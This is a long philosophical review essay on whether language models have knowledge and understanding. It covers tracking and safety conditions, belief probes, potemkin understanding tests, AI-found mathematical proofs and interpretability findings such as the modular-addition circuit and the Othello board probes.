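The third condition is called sensitivity. The fourth adds a further requirement because it also covers situations that differ slightly from the actual one but in which the claim is still true. Together they require the belief to track the truth. The travellers in the desert fail the third condition because the mirage would have convinced them even if there had been no water.

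Tracking belongs with the other five definitions because it may be the easiest to test by experiment. A researcher can't rerun history with Messi at another club, but can train two copies of a small model on the same text, with one other club substituted for his real one in every report of the transfer that the second copy sees. If the second copy then says Messi plays for the substituted club, the answer depends on the reports. The reports would certainly have been different if he had signed for another club. To test the fourth condition, the researcher would vary things that don't affect where he plays, such as the order of the training text, the random starting parameters and the wording of the question, and check that the answer stays the same. Putting an altered news report into the prompt would be easier, but that tests how the model reads a report, not what it learned in training.

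The test also applies to facts that change over time. Suppose a model finished training in 2025 and can't search the web. If Messi had left Inter Miami in 2026, the model would still have named Inter Miami as his club. Its belief about where he plays now is true but insensitive, so by Nozick's theory it isn't knowledge. The model can still know where he played in 2025, and a model that looks up today's news before answering can know where he plays today.

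That verdict may be too harsh. In an example by Ernest Sosa, a man drops a rubbish bag down the chute of his building and a little later believes that it is in the basement. Surely he knows this, even though he would have believed the same thing if the bag had caught on something on the way down. Much of what people know about the present depends on assuming that things have gone as usual, and a model's belief about Messi is no worse for depending on the same assumption.

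The theory has stranger consequences, which explain why most epistemologists now reject the sensitivity condition. George sees his hands and knows that he has them, but he doesn't know that he isn't a handless victim of an evil demon's deception, because if he were, he would still believe that he wasn't. Similarly, a model could know which club Messi joined without knowing that nobody had forged its training text. It could even know a conjunction without knowing one of its parts. Wolff (1998), in *Philosophical Explanations*, reports that many critics take this result to refute the theory. For example, the claim that Messi joined Inter Miami and nobody forged the training text would most likely be false because he had joined another club, in which case the model wouldn't believe it. So the model knows the whole claim but not its second half. Nozick accepted this kind of result and therefore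 rejected closure. The first definition in the table requires closure, so no model could satisfy both theories by the same behaviour.

The conditions also require a fixed method of forming beliefs, because it matters whether the model recalls an answer or searches for it. *Sensitivity theory and the individuation of belief-formation methods* argues that the third condition needs narrowly defined methods and the fourth needs broad ones. For a model, the method could be anything from "answering this exact prompt" to "answering questions about football". Under the narrow definition, it doesn't matter whether the model gives the same answer when the prompt is reworded, while under the broad one, a single misleading prompt could mean that the model doesn't have the knowledge.

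Many philosophers prefer a related condition called safety, which requires the claim to be true in all nearby situations where the person believes it. A model's belief about Messi's club would be safe while he is settled there and unsafe when he is about to leave, even though nothing inside the model changes. This seems right for facts that go out of date, but somebody has to decide which situations are nearby.

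### Knowledge first

Timothy Williamson instead concludes from decades of failed definitions that knowledge can't be broken down into belief plus other ingredients. He argues that knowledge is basic and that other notions should be explained in terms of it. A person's evidence, for example, is whatever they know. If he is right, there is no formula for what people know, so the lack of an agreed one for models is no reason to deny that they know anything.

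This definition is the hardest of the five to translate. Calling knowledge "primitive" means that it cannot be explained in simpler terms, which does not imply that a separate part of the model stores it. Williamson also holds that knowing is a factive state, meaning that nobody can be in it unless the claim is true, so inspecting the parameters alone could not show whether a model knows something. If Messi signs for another club tomorrow, a model that now knows where he plays will be wrong, even though its parameters will not have changed. A researcher could at best find what the model contributes to knowing, and would still have to check whether the claim is true.

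Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, make better use of the approach. They draw on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who argues that evidence is knowledge from which people successfully infer more knowledge. Tycho Brahe observed the planets, Johannes Kepler inferred from Brahe's observations that they move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton inferred the law of gravitation from Kepler's result. Kepler's result was Newton's evidence, even though Kepler had inferred it rather than observed it. Evidence therefore doesn't have to come directly from the senses, and neither does knowledge.

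This is a good answer to Bender and Koller's octopus argument, at least about knowledge. People have never seen a quark, and most of what they know about quarks comes from numbers on screens and other people's reports. People can know the melting point of lead long after forgetting how they learned it. If the islanders had sent enough facts through the cable, the octopus's lack of direct contact with the islands would not by itself stop it from knowing some of those facts.

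Gomes and Shyam go further and argue that some AI systems have had knowledge, because people have learned new things about chess, Go and protein folding from their output. That output served as evidence, they argue, and evidence is knowledge, so the systems had knowledge. This last step is too quick. When a thermometer reading is a scientist's evidence that water is boiling, the scientist knows what the thermometer reads, but the thermometer doesn't. Gomes and Shyam would reply that AI systems, unlike thermometers, have states that work like beliefs. Perhaps they do, but then the argument depends on showing that they do, not on the output having served as evidence. Gomes and Shyam also define knowledge as justified true belief, which Williamson rejects. Their argument covers only knowledge that can be put into sentences, and they grant that a language model doesn't know how to ride a bicycle.

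### Good sources and useful answers

Zagzebski defines knowledge as belief that arises from acts of intellectual virtue, such as care and open-mindedness. It would be odd to call a model's parameters open-minded, but the underlying idea that it matters how the believer came to be right still applies to models.

Sosa defines knowledge as belief that is true because of the believer's skill. He gives the example of an archer who shoots skilfully. One gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back, so it hits the target by luck rather than because of the archer's skill.

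To apply this to a model, one can trace an answer to the training text that influenced it most and check whether that source is good. This works best for obscure facts. Messi's club appears in a great many documents, from match reports to fan gossip, so no single one is the source of the answer. A more informative test would be to train a small model on text without the careful reports and see whether it still answers correctly. If it does so from gossip alone, its success depends little on good sources.

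Checking the source is also a weaker test than Sosa's theory, on which it is based. In the hoax case, the newspaper is normally reliable, so the answer would pass a check of its reputation. Sosa would not count the answer as knowledge, because the newspaper's reliability isn't why the answer is right. A test faithful to his theory has to check why the source was right on that occasion.

Sosa's theory also has awkward cases. Suppose a model with a search tool opens the one genuine club website among a hundred convincing fakes, and reads the team list correctly. This is based on a well-known case in which a driver looks at the only real barn in a county full of painted barn fronts. Most people say the driver doesn't know it is a barn. Sosa accepts that he does, but says he lacks a further, reflective kind of knowledge.

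The last definition, which Fierro and colleagues draw from J. L. Austin, requires a model to be able to use what it knows. For example, a model that knows Messi plays for Inter Miami should conclude, on reading that the team is out of the play-offs, that he has no more play-off matches this season. Many models could complete "Messi plays for" correctly and still miss this consequence, so this is a harder and more useful test than completion.

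Usefulness doesn't guarantee truth. Newton's mechanics is false in detail but supports excellent predictions about falling objects. Conversely, someone who counts the tiles in a bathroom knows how many there are, even though that fact may support hardly any predictions that matter to anyone. The definition also depends heavily on the word "relevant", and whoever writes the test decides what it means. This definition is close to an ability-based account of understanding, and both specify little about how the model gets its answers.

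### Does a model believe anything?

Four of the five definitions require belief, so a model without beliefs cannot have knowledge under them. Herrmann and Levinstein reject one quick argument that models lack beliefs, namely that they only predict the next token. What a system was trained to do is different from how it does it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people still track the truth because doing so helps them leave descendants.

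They propose four standards for an internal state to count as something like a belief. Researchers would use a probe to read off whether the model represents a sentence as true, then check whether the state they found meets the standards.

- Accuracy: the readings should mostly be right on settled questions that the model ought to get right.
- Coherence: "Messi plays for Inter Miami" and "Inter Miami have Messi in their team" should get the same reading, and the denial of either should get the opposite one.
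- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state should work for football, chemistry and geography.
- Use: the model should rely on the state in producing its output, so changing it should change the answers that depend on it.

All four come in degrees. The early evidence was mixed. One set of probes scored over 80% on common facts, but only 40% to 60% once the researchers added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Other work found that truth seemed to lie in different directions in the model's internal space for positive and negative sentences about cities, which counts against uniformity. But altering a model's internal states changed whether it called a statement true, which supports use.

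No single standard is enough. On any list of settled facts, the true statements are also the widely accepted ones, so an accurate probe might be detecting popularity rather than truth. Coherence doesn't separate the two either, because what most people believe can also be fairly coherent. The accuracy standard also makes it hard to attribute beliefs to a model that somebody has systematically deceived, though such a model seems to be just the kind that has false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein chose accuracy over reasonableness because truth is easier to check.

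Some researchers doubted in 2024 that anyone could find stable beliefs in models from behaviour alone. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had more success with this approach than those doubts would suggest. They start from the view that a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its actions well. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. For each case they asked 16 questions, including a direct request for a probability and 13 yes-or-no decisions.

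Many of the decisions were the same problem in different forms. A bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise is worth taking if the probability of illness is above one third. So is a test, if missing an illness is twice as bad as a false alarm. Smolin and Wilder then asked whether a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, could account for all the answers to a case. For each yes-or-no decision $j$, they assumed that

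$$\log \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log \frac{z}{1-z}$$

with $\beta_j$ positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated $z$ from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' stated probabilities were good measures of $z$. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less coherent and often needed a higher degree of belief to say yes when the question was a bet.

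This is good evidence that capable models have something that works like belief in these settings. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all of the evidence and still deny that this is belief. The evidence also concerns judgements about cases described in the prompt, whereas the Messi question is about what a model retains from training. A natural next step would be to ask the same 16 kinds of question about facts retained from training.

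Even if a model has beliefs, its confidence may be a poor guide to what it knows. In an example by Colin Radford, Albert thinks he is only guessing when he answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, but he gets most of the quiz questions right because he once learned the dates. Radford says that Albert knows the date without believing it. Others reply that he does believe it, or that he doesn't know it. A model is like Albert if it gives the right year with a confidence of 0.6 but is right far more than 60% of the time on similar questions. If knowledge required a confidence of at least 0.95, the model would not count as knowing the year, though an examiner might well say that it does.

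It is also unclear whether these beliefs belong to the model or to a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So two conversations with the same model can involve different beliefs. If only one includes today's football news, the model may know Messi's current club in that conversation but only his former club in the other.

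Conversations can also change a model's apparent beliefs too easily. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), which also attributes beliefs by how well they predict behaviour, describes models' beliefs as much less stable than those of people or animals. One reason it gives is that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a user writes that Messi has just signed for Orlando City and the model goes along with it, its belief may have changed, or it may be helping with a story. One way to find out is to ask, in the same conversation, which club's tickets to buy for a child who wants to see him play.

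## Understanding as passing the right examination questions

One question can test whether somebody knows where Messi plays. Testing whether they understand what a haiku is takes more evidence, because the concept applies to an unlimited number of poems. Yet most teachers are satisfied once a pupil explains that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines why so little evidence is enough for people, and whether it is also enough for language models.

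Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. A pupil who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question about the middle line exposes the mistake. A model might misunderstand haiku in a way that no person does and still answer the question correctly. They call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

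### Keystone sets

Let $X$ be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, including possible examples and possible definitions. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f: X \to \{0,1\}$ that accepts or rejects each string. One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people can have, and $F_l$ is the set that language models can have. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of strings such that, for every $f$ in $F_h$,

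$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \implies f = f^*$$

A model has potemkin understanding if it gets everything in $S$ right but $f \neq f^*$.

Suppose the concept is "grandmother" and there are only four items to classify. Some small children think only their mother's mother counts, and others think only their father's mother does.

| Item | Correct | First child | Second child | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
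| Mother's mother | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Father's mother | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mother's aunt | No | No | No | Yes |
| Father's cousin | No | No | No | No |

The first two items form a keystone set, because any child who accepts both has the concept right. Asking children about the aunt is unnecessary, since they all give the same answer. But the model accepts the aunt as well as both grandmothers, so it passes the test and still has the concept wrong. Four yes-or-no items allow 16 interpretations, four of which are consistent with accepting the first two items. The test works for children only because no child holds any of the three incorrect ones.

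Mancoridis and colleagues state that keystone sets are valid tests for models if $F_l = F_h$. This condition is stronger than necessary. A keystone set $S$ is a valid test for models as long as no model has a wrong interpretation that passes $S$, even if models make many mistakes that people never make.

On this account, understanding a concept is the ability to sort every relevant string correctly, by whatever means. A lookup table with a correct entry for every such string would therefore understand the concept. Passing the examination is only evidence of the ability. The account also does not distinguish between concepts that apply to the same things. If "half full" and "half empty" apply to exactly the same descriptions of glasses, they have the same $f^*$.

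Taken literally, the definition is far too strict, because a single wrong answer makes $f$ differ from $f^*$. A poet who miscounts the syllables in one line would not understand haikus. In their experiments, Mancoridis and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting how often a model gives a wrong answer.

### Models that could define but not apply

The researchers chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models available in early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined each concept. They marked 94.2% of the definitions correct.

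They treated a correct definition as the keystone, then asked the models to judge whether something was an example of the concept, write an example that met extra constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

| Task | Wrong after a correct definition | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 28% | 24% | 33% |
| Generate | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit | 40% | 29% | 52% |

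Mancoridis and colleagues give the first figure as 0.55 because they double the error rate on classification, so that 1 means guessing. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that this makes the numbers look bigger and halves all three columns, but the doubling seems to affect only classification. Two models have a failure rate of 1.00, with a standard error of zero, for generating examples from game theory, which makes sense only if they failed every time.

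In one striking failure, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. Other failures may have little to do with the concept. A game theory task could require a table of payoffs in which no number appears twice, or one with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can gain without somebody else losing). Someone could understand Pareto optimality and still get such a table wrong. Gemini 2.0 failed all the generation tasks in game theory but only 18% of those about biases.

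The labels for biases are also debatable. The examples were Reddit posts by people asking whether they were overreacting, and the correct answer was the one that at least two of three psychologists chose. Six of the seven models had their highest classification error rates on these posts.

### Models that disagree with themselves

A model could apply a wrong interpretation consistently, or it could have no stable interpretation. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they asked each model whether its own items were examples. The models contradicted themselves 11% of the time overall, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The rates ranged from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o.

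These contradictions are a problem for the definition as well as for the models, because a function gives only one value for each string. If a model produces a pair of words as a slant rhyme and then classifies the pair as not being one, there is no single $f$ to compare with $f^*$. Some of these contradictions also have a more ordinary explanation. Writing is harder than recognising, and many people can tell when a haiku they have written is wrong.

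A second procedure started from examination questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote related questions, answered them, and then graded both its answers and versions of them in which it had been asked to insert a subtle error. In one case, Claude correctly answered that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then rejected this answer when grading it.

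The grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own mistakes. That claim is too strong, since a model that fails to insert a convincing error may just be bad at inserting errors. Such failures might also help explain why o3-mini hardly ever contradicted itself on the first test, but its grades differed from the expected ones 33% of the time on the second, which puzzled the LessWrong critic.

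*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), a follow-up, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts and found that consistency depends heavily on the task. In one task, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answer the rewritten question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 on this task and 0.86 when judging its own examples of a concept.

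Among the ten models compared, the more consistent ones repeated more mistakes from a set of medical errors that physicians had confirmed. Ten is a small sample, and within a single model, consistency didn't predict which concepts it would get wrong. Still, the result is a useful warning against treating coherence as understanding.

### The missing list of human misreadings

The definition of a keystone set depends on $F_h$, but Mancoridis and colleagues never list $F_h$ for any of their 32 concepts. They assume that anyone who can define a concept can use it. The LessWrong critic replies that students memorise definitions and pass examinations without understanding much. If some people can recite a definition that they can't apply, the definition isn't a keystone, and a model with the same gap is failing in the same way as those people.

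Testing people on the same tasks would have helped to settle this. Mancoridis and colleagues instead show selected mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. The critic doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. That doubt seems right for rhymes but is less obviously right for payoff tables.

In some subjects, teachers have made a good start on the missing list with concept inventories, multiple-choice tests designed to reveal common misconceptions. These tests can show whether models and students choose the same wrong answers.

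*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compares the mistakes of language models and students on 3,202 multiple-choice questions, each with one right and three wrong options. When the models got a question wrong, they chose the students' most common wrong answer about half the time or slightly more, compared with a third of the time for a random choice among the wrong options. The models were fairly small open ones, and the overlap could arise because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Even so, $F_l$ and $F_h$ clearly have something in common.

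A language model can outscore students on a test and still repeatedly fail a question that most of them get right. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) used a physics test that had never been online. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, while 267 students averaged 62%. GPT-5.2 got one question wrong in all 30 attempts, although about 84% of the students got it right. It ran with its reasoning switched off, and turning it on raised its average to about 85%. Most of the models' failures came from misreading the pictures.

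The most telling failure came from one word in an English translation, which used "comoving" for an Italian phrase that just means "attached to the body". In physics, "comoving" suggests relativity, and GPT-5.2 gave the wrong answer in 97% of attempts. When the researchers changed the word to "attached", it was right 80% of the time. A human examiner would be unlikely to think of testing for this.

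Tufino and colleagues also found that the models' errors clustered on one option, while the students' errors were more spread out. This is weaker evidence of a difference than it looks, because they compared 267 different students with one model asked 30 times. A single student asked the same question 30 times would probably repeat the same mistake.

### A pass as weaker evidence

Researchers who design psychological tests have a probabilistic version of the condition $F_l = F_h$. Tom Sühr and colleagues apply it to language models in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025). A test is measurement invariant if

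$$F(X \mid \xi = y, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Here $X$ stands for the answers, $\xi$ for the trait the test is meant to measure, $g$ for the group, and $F$ for the probability distribution of the answers. People and models with the same level of the trait should be equally likely to give any given set of answers. Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers need evidence of this before they can interpret a model's score as they would a person's.

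This version allows for students who memorise, and it shows that a test that fails the condition can still be useful. Suppose that half of the people and half of the models taking a test lack a concept, and that everyone who has it passes. If the test wrongly passes 5% of the people who lack the concept, the probability that a person who passes has it is $0.5/(0.5 + 0.025)$, or about 95%. If it wrongly passes 40% of the models that lack the concept, the probability for a model is $0.5/(0.5 + 0.2)$, or about 71%. Passing still raises the model's probability above the initial 50%, but a careful examiner would ask more questions.

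### Asking more questions

A longer test can work without a list of misreadings. Suppose an examiner draws questions at random from all the uses of a concept that matter, and a model answers 300 in a row correctly. A model with an error rate of 1% would manage this only about 5% of the time, so the tested model's true error rate is probably below 1%, however strange its mistakes are. But the examiner needs 300 questions instead of two, and has to decide which uses matter. The result is also weak evidence of how well the model would answer other kinds of question, and it is unreliable if the developers trained the model on the test.

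Asking more questions of the same kind may not improve the test much. When Mancoridis and colleagues required models to classify several examples correctly as well as give a correct definition, the models that passed did only modestly better on ten further examples.

Variety seems to help more, according to *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026). The paper uses ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. It adds five tasks in which a model must write the rule as a program, judge new pairs, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair and work backwards from an output.

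GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models from 2026 solved between 63% and 89% of the ordinary puzzles, but passed all five further tasks on only 21% to 58%. Requiring a model to pass all five explains part of the drop, because a model with a 90% chance on each of five independent tasks would pass them all only 59% of the time. On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five tasks on more than 8%. The models mostly ran with little reasoning. The researchers didn't measure how people do on the five tasks, so these results, like the original ones, lack a human comparison.

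Beger and colleagues then retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed everything. Giving it five different tasks exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when they gave it the same task five times. When they repeated the examination with ten new sets of questions, GPT-5.4 failed at least once on 15 of the 20 puzzles. Passing the examination once was therefore weak evidence that it could use a puzzle's rule reliably.

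They also report that when a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, its answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. The low figure is not very surprising, since a wrong answer can't agree with a fully correct program. It is more interesting that a model could infer the rule well enough to program it and then fail to apply it.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) found a similar gap with invented laws of physics. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed all 15 trials between them. Typically, a model correctly named the invented law, a steady exponential decay, but then calculated the answer with a formula from ordinary physics. Models newer than those of early 2025 therefore still show the gap between describing and applying, at least on tests built to find it. The gap may not be specific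 to models, because people also fall back on familiar rules when they have just learned a strange one.

### When the answer is a new theorem

In all these tests, the examiner knows the right answers. In November 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated solutions to problems whose answers no examiner knew. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes one of them, a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture.

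The conjecture is about polytopes, which generalize polygons and polyhedra to higher dimensions. The distance between two corners of a polytope is the number of edges on the shortest route between them along its edges. In a cube, the largest distance is three, between opposite corners. Let $\Delta(d, n)$ be the largest distance in any polytope with $d$ dimensions and $n$ flat sides. The conjecture was that $\Delta(d, n)$ never exceeds some fixed polynomial in $d$ and $n$. In 2010, Kalai led an online collaboration that tried to prove or disprove it. The disproof, which the proof checker Lean has verified, shows that every such polynomial is too small for some polytopes.

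If a person had found this disproof, nobody would doubt that they understood what a polytope is, and the disproof would be a nearly ideal keystone. But the argument for keystones relies on the fact that people misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways, so it doesn't let us infer anything about a model's understanding from the disproof.

That conclusion is too sceptical. A model can copy the definition of a haiku from its training text, but not a disproof that nobody has written. The system also can't be a machine like Block's, with every answer written down in advance, because its builders didn't have this answer. A long proof uses its concepts many times, and Lean rejects it if a single step fails, so a system that misunderstands the concepts has far fewer ways to pass than it would with a one-line definition. On an ability-based account, we should therefore credit the system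 with considerable understanding of polytopes, even if it makes odd mistakes elsewhere.

A proof is only one of the things an examiner could ask for. *Beyond World Models* (2025) points out that many mathematicians can easily check Don Zagier's famously short proof about sums of two squares but struggle to understand it. It uses the philosopher Jeremy Avigad's list of abilities, which includes picking out the key steps of a proof and giving an overview of its strategy. An examiner could ask an AI system to do both, and to say what happens if the problem changes. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the OpenAI result already covers one such change, in which each step may cross a face of the polytope instead of following an edge. Huiberts had not looked at the proof and believed the result because of the Lean certificate, so one can know that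 the conjecture is false without understanding why.

Some mathematicians want more than correct proofs. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Timothy Gowers, who observed in August 2026 that AI's successes so far were mostly counterexamples, found through wide knowledge and a willingness to try unpromising routes. Gowers proposed the harder test of proving theorems by surprising methods that seem natural in hindsight. The Hirsch disproof is another counterexample, but OpenAI released a proof of the sunflower conjecture, an old problem about families of sets, on the same day. It may take years to judge whether that proof's methods will seem natural. Failing the test wouldn't show a lack of understanding, since most mathematicians never pass it and nobody concludes that they don't understand mathematics.

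*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) argues that mathematics aims at understanding, so finding proofs isn't enough. That argument is a good reason to want proofs that people can learn from. It doesn't bear directly on whether a system that finds proofs understands them, since a brilliant mathematician can write an unreadable proof.

*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) goes further and denies that theorems generated by AI count as contributions to mathematics, because the AI would conjecture and prove them for the wrong reasons. Even a good textbook by an AI would contribute only through the ideas it prompted in human readers. An ability-based account of understanding has to either reject the requirement about reasons or add it to the requirement about abilities. The argument also doesn't fit the Hirsch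 conjecture well, because people posed the problem and had spent years trying to solve it for their own reasons.

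## Understanding as having an internal model of the subject

Ned Block's machine looks up every reply in a table that its builders wrote in advance. Most people deny that it understands anything. The builders did all the thinking, and the table's entries are independent of one another. If you changed the entry for "What is the capital of France?" to "Lyon", the machine would still answer "Paris" when asked which city is the French capital.

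Model-based accounts explain this verdict by the table's lack of an internal model of France. An internal model is a structure whose parts correspond to parts of the subject and depend on one another in similar ways.

In a related thought experiment, John Searle's Chinese Room (1980), a person who knows only English sits in a room and follows a huge rule-book for answering Chinese messages in Chinese. The replies are good, but the person doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. The main objection is that the person is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the whole book and still not understand Chinese.

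The systems reply is right that the person's ignorance doesn't settle whether the room understands, but it doesn't establish that the whole system does. I think that depends on what is in the book. If the book only pairs messages with replies, the room is Block's lookup table with a person doing the lookups. If it has rules for keeping track of what the messages are about, the room can count as having some understanding under a model-based account.

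### Four conditions

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, turns the idea into a definition. A system $S$ understands a property $p$ of a target $T$ to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. $S$ contains a part $M$ that works as an adequate model of some aspect of $T$.
2. $M$ tracks $p$ systematically, without memorising it.
3. Stable bridge principles connect the terms of $M$ with those of $T$.
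4. $S$ can use $M$ to derive $p$, at least approximately.

A model is adequate if it is good enough for its purpose, so it may simplify its subject. Bridge principles determine what the model's numbers stand for. EQUATION, the imaginary program that computes how far an object falls, needs the conventions that $t$ is a time in seconds and $d$ a distance in metres, because otherwise $d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$ is only arithmetic. With these conventions, EQUATION meets all four conditions, whereas LOOK-UP, which returns entries from a table, fails the second.

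To separate tracking from memorising, Freeborn uses compression. A hypothesis $H$ compresses the data $D$ if

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D)$$

where $L$ is the length of the shortest description in bits, and $L(D \mid H)$ is what remains to be described once you have $H$. Take addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 comes to 13 because 126 is 13 more than 113. There are 12,769 possible sums, and listing their answers takes about 87,000 bits. One short line of code replaces the whole list.

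This test is harder to apply to a neural network. Freeborn trained a small one on 60% of these sums. It soon got the training sums right but failed on the others until much more training raised its accuracy on those to nearly 100%. It had evidently learned something general. But with the dimensions Freeborn gives, the network has more than 400,000 parameters, so a file containing them would be far longer than the list. Freeborn therefore appeals to the network's effective description length, which is much harder to measure.

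Another test is whether predictions stay the same when irrelevant details change, such as the lighting in a photograph. This test is easier to measure, but someone has to decide which details are irrelevant.

It can also be unclear where the system ends. Freeborn trained a network to compute a function that equals zero on the surface of a doughnut. The learned surface had one hole, as it should, and Freeborn credits the system with understanding this. But a separate program extracted the surface and counted the hole. Freeborn treats the extraction step as part of the system in one footnote and as the investigator's tool in another. The choice matters because Freeborn doesn't count an investigator's later analysis as the system deriving anything.

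A similar question about credit arises with a network trained on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. When the designers built in the assumption of an elliptical orbit, the network learned an eccentricity of about 0.096, close to the modern 0.093. A version without that assumption learned only curves that fitted the observations. Freeborn grants that it is debatable how much of the understanding belongs to the learned part.

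### Understanding as compression

According to the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, to understand a subject is to have a compressed representation of it from which you can recover information when you need it. This is a hybrid of the two kinds of account, because the representation is internal but recovering information from it is an ability. It correctly implies that the person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it lacks understanding. That person can't recover the information they need from the representation.

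A compact representation can still be a poor one. A program that recognises cows by the grass behind them compresses its training photographs very well but will fail on a cow standing on a beach.

Compression can also go too far. "Lightning, arson, a campfire or a faulty power line" covers many forest fires but does not specify what caused any particular one. To account for this, the formal logic of understanding in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) gives explanations numerical grades, and joining two useful explanations with "or" always produces one with a lower grade than either.

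### Three tiers and their internal signatures

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that understanding consists in seeing connections. They distinguish three tiers of understanding and link each to something researchers can look for inside a model.

| Tier | What the model connects | Internal signature | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
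| Conceptual understanding | Different descriptions of one thing | A feature, which is a direction in the model's internal space | The Golden Gate Bridge, described in any language or shown in a picture |
| State-of-the-world understanding | Things and the facts about them | Links between features, and internal states that change with events | Michael Jordan and basketball; the position in a board game |
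| Principled understanding | Many facts and the rule behind them | A circuit, which is a small group of parts that computes the answers | Addition on the 113-hour clock |

The bridge feature comes from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When the company's researchers held the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature can affect what the model writes. But the feature never gets that strong in normal use, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what it does then.

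The second tier combines two different things. One is knowledge of a single fact, such as a stored link between Michael Jordan and basketball, which it would be odd to call understanding. The other is an internal state that tracks a changing situation, which is a better candidate for understanding because its parts depend on one another.

The clock circuit is the clearest case of the third tier. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer model adds $a$ and $b$. It places each number at an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles, and going past 113 leads back to the start. It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

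$$\sum_k \cos \frac{2\pi k (a + b - c)}{113}$$

where $k$ takes five values, each a different speed of going round the circle. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct. At $k = 1$, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998, which is nearly a tie. At $k = 20$ it scores only 0.44, but now an answer that is off by 17 scores 0.998. Only the correct answer scores highly at every speed.

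Nobody taught the model this method. Nanda and colleagues switched off different parts of the model at different points in training and found that the circuit formed while the model still relied on memorised sums. A penalty on large parameters then gradually removed them. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the circuit meets the main conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding. That seems generous, since the model can't produce an explanation of why the method works, but it does replace thousands of separate facts with one procedure.

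### The board inside an Othello model

In Othello, a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who holds each square. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on such lists, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It predicted legal moves very reliably, even when they excluded a quarter of all possible continuations from the training data and tested it on games from that quarter.

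They then trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to tell from the model's internal states whether the square was black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, and the same kind of probe failed on an untrained network.

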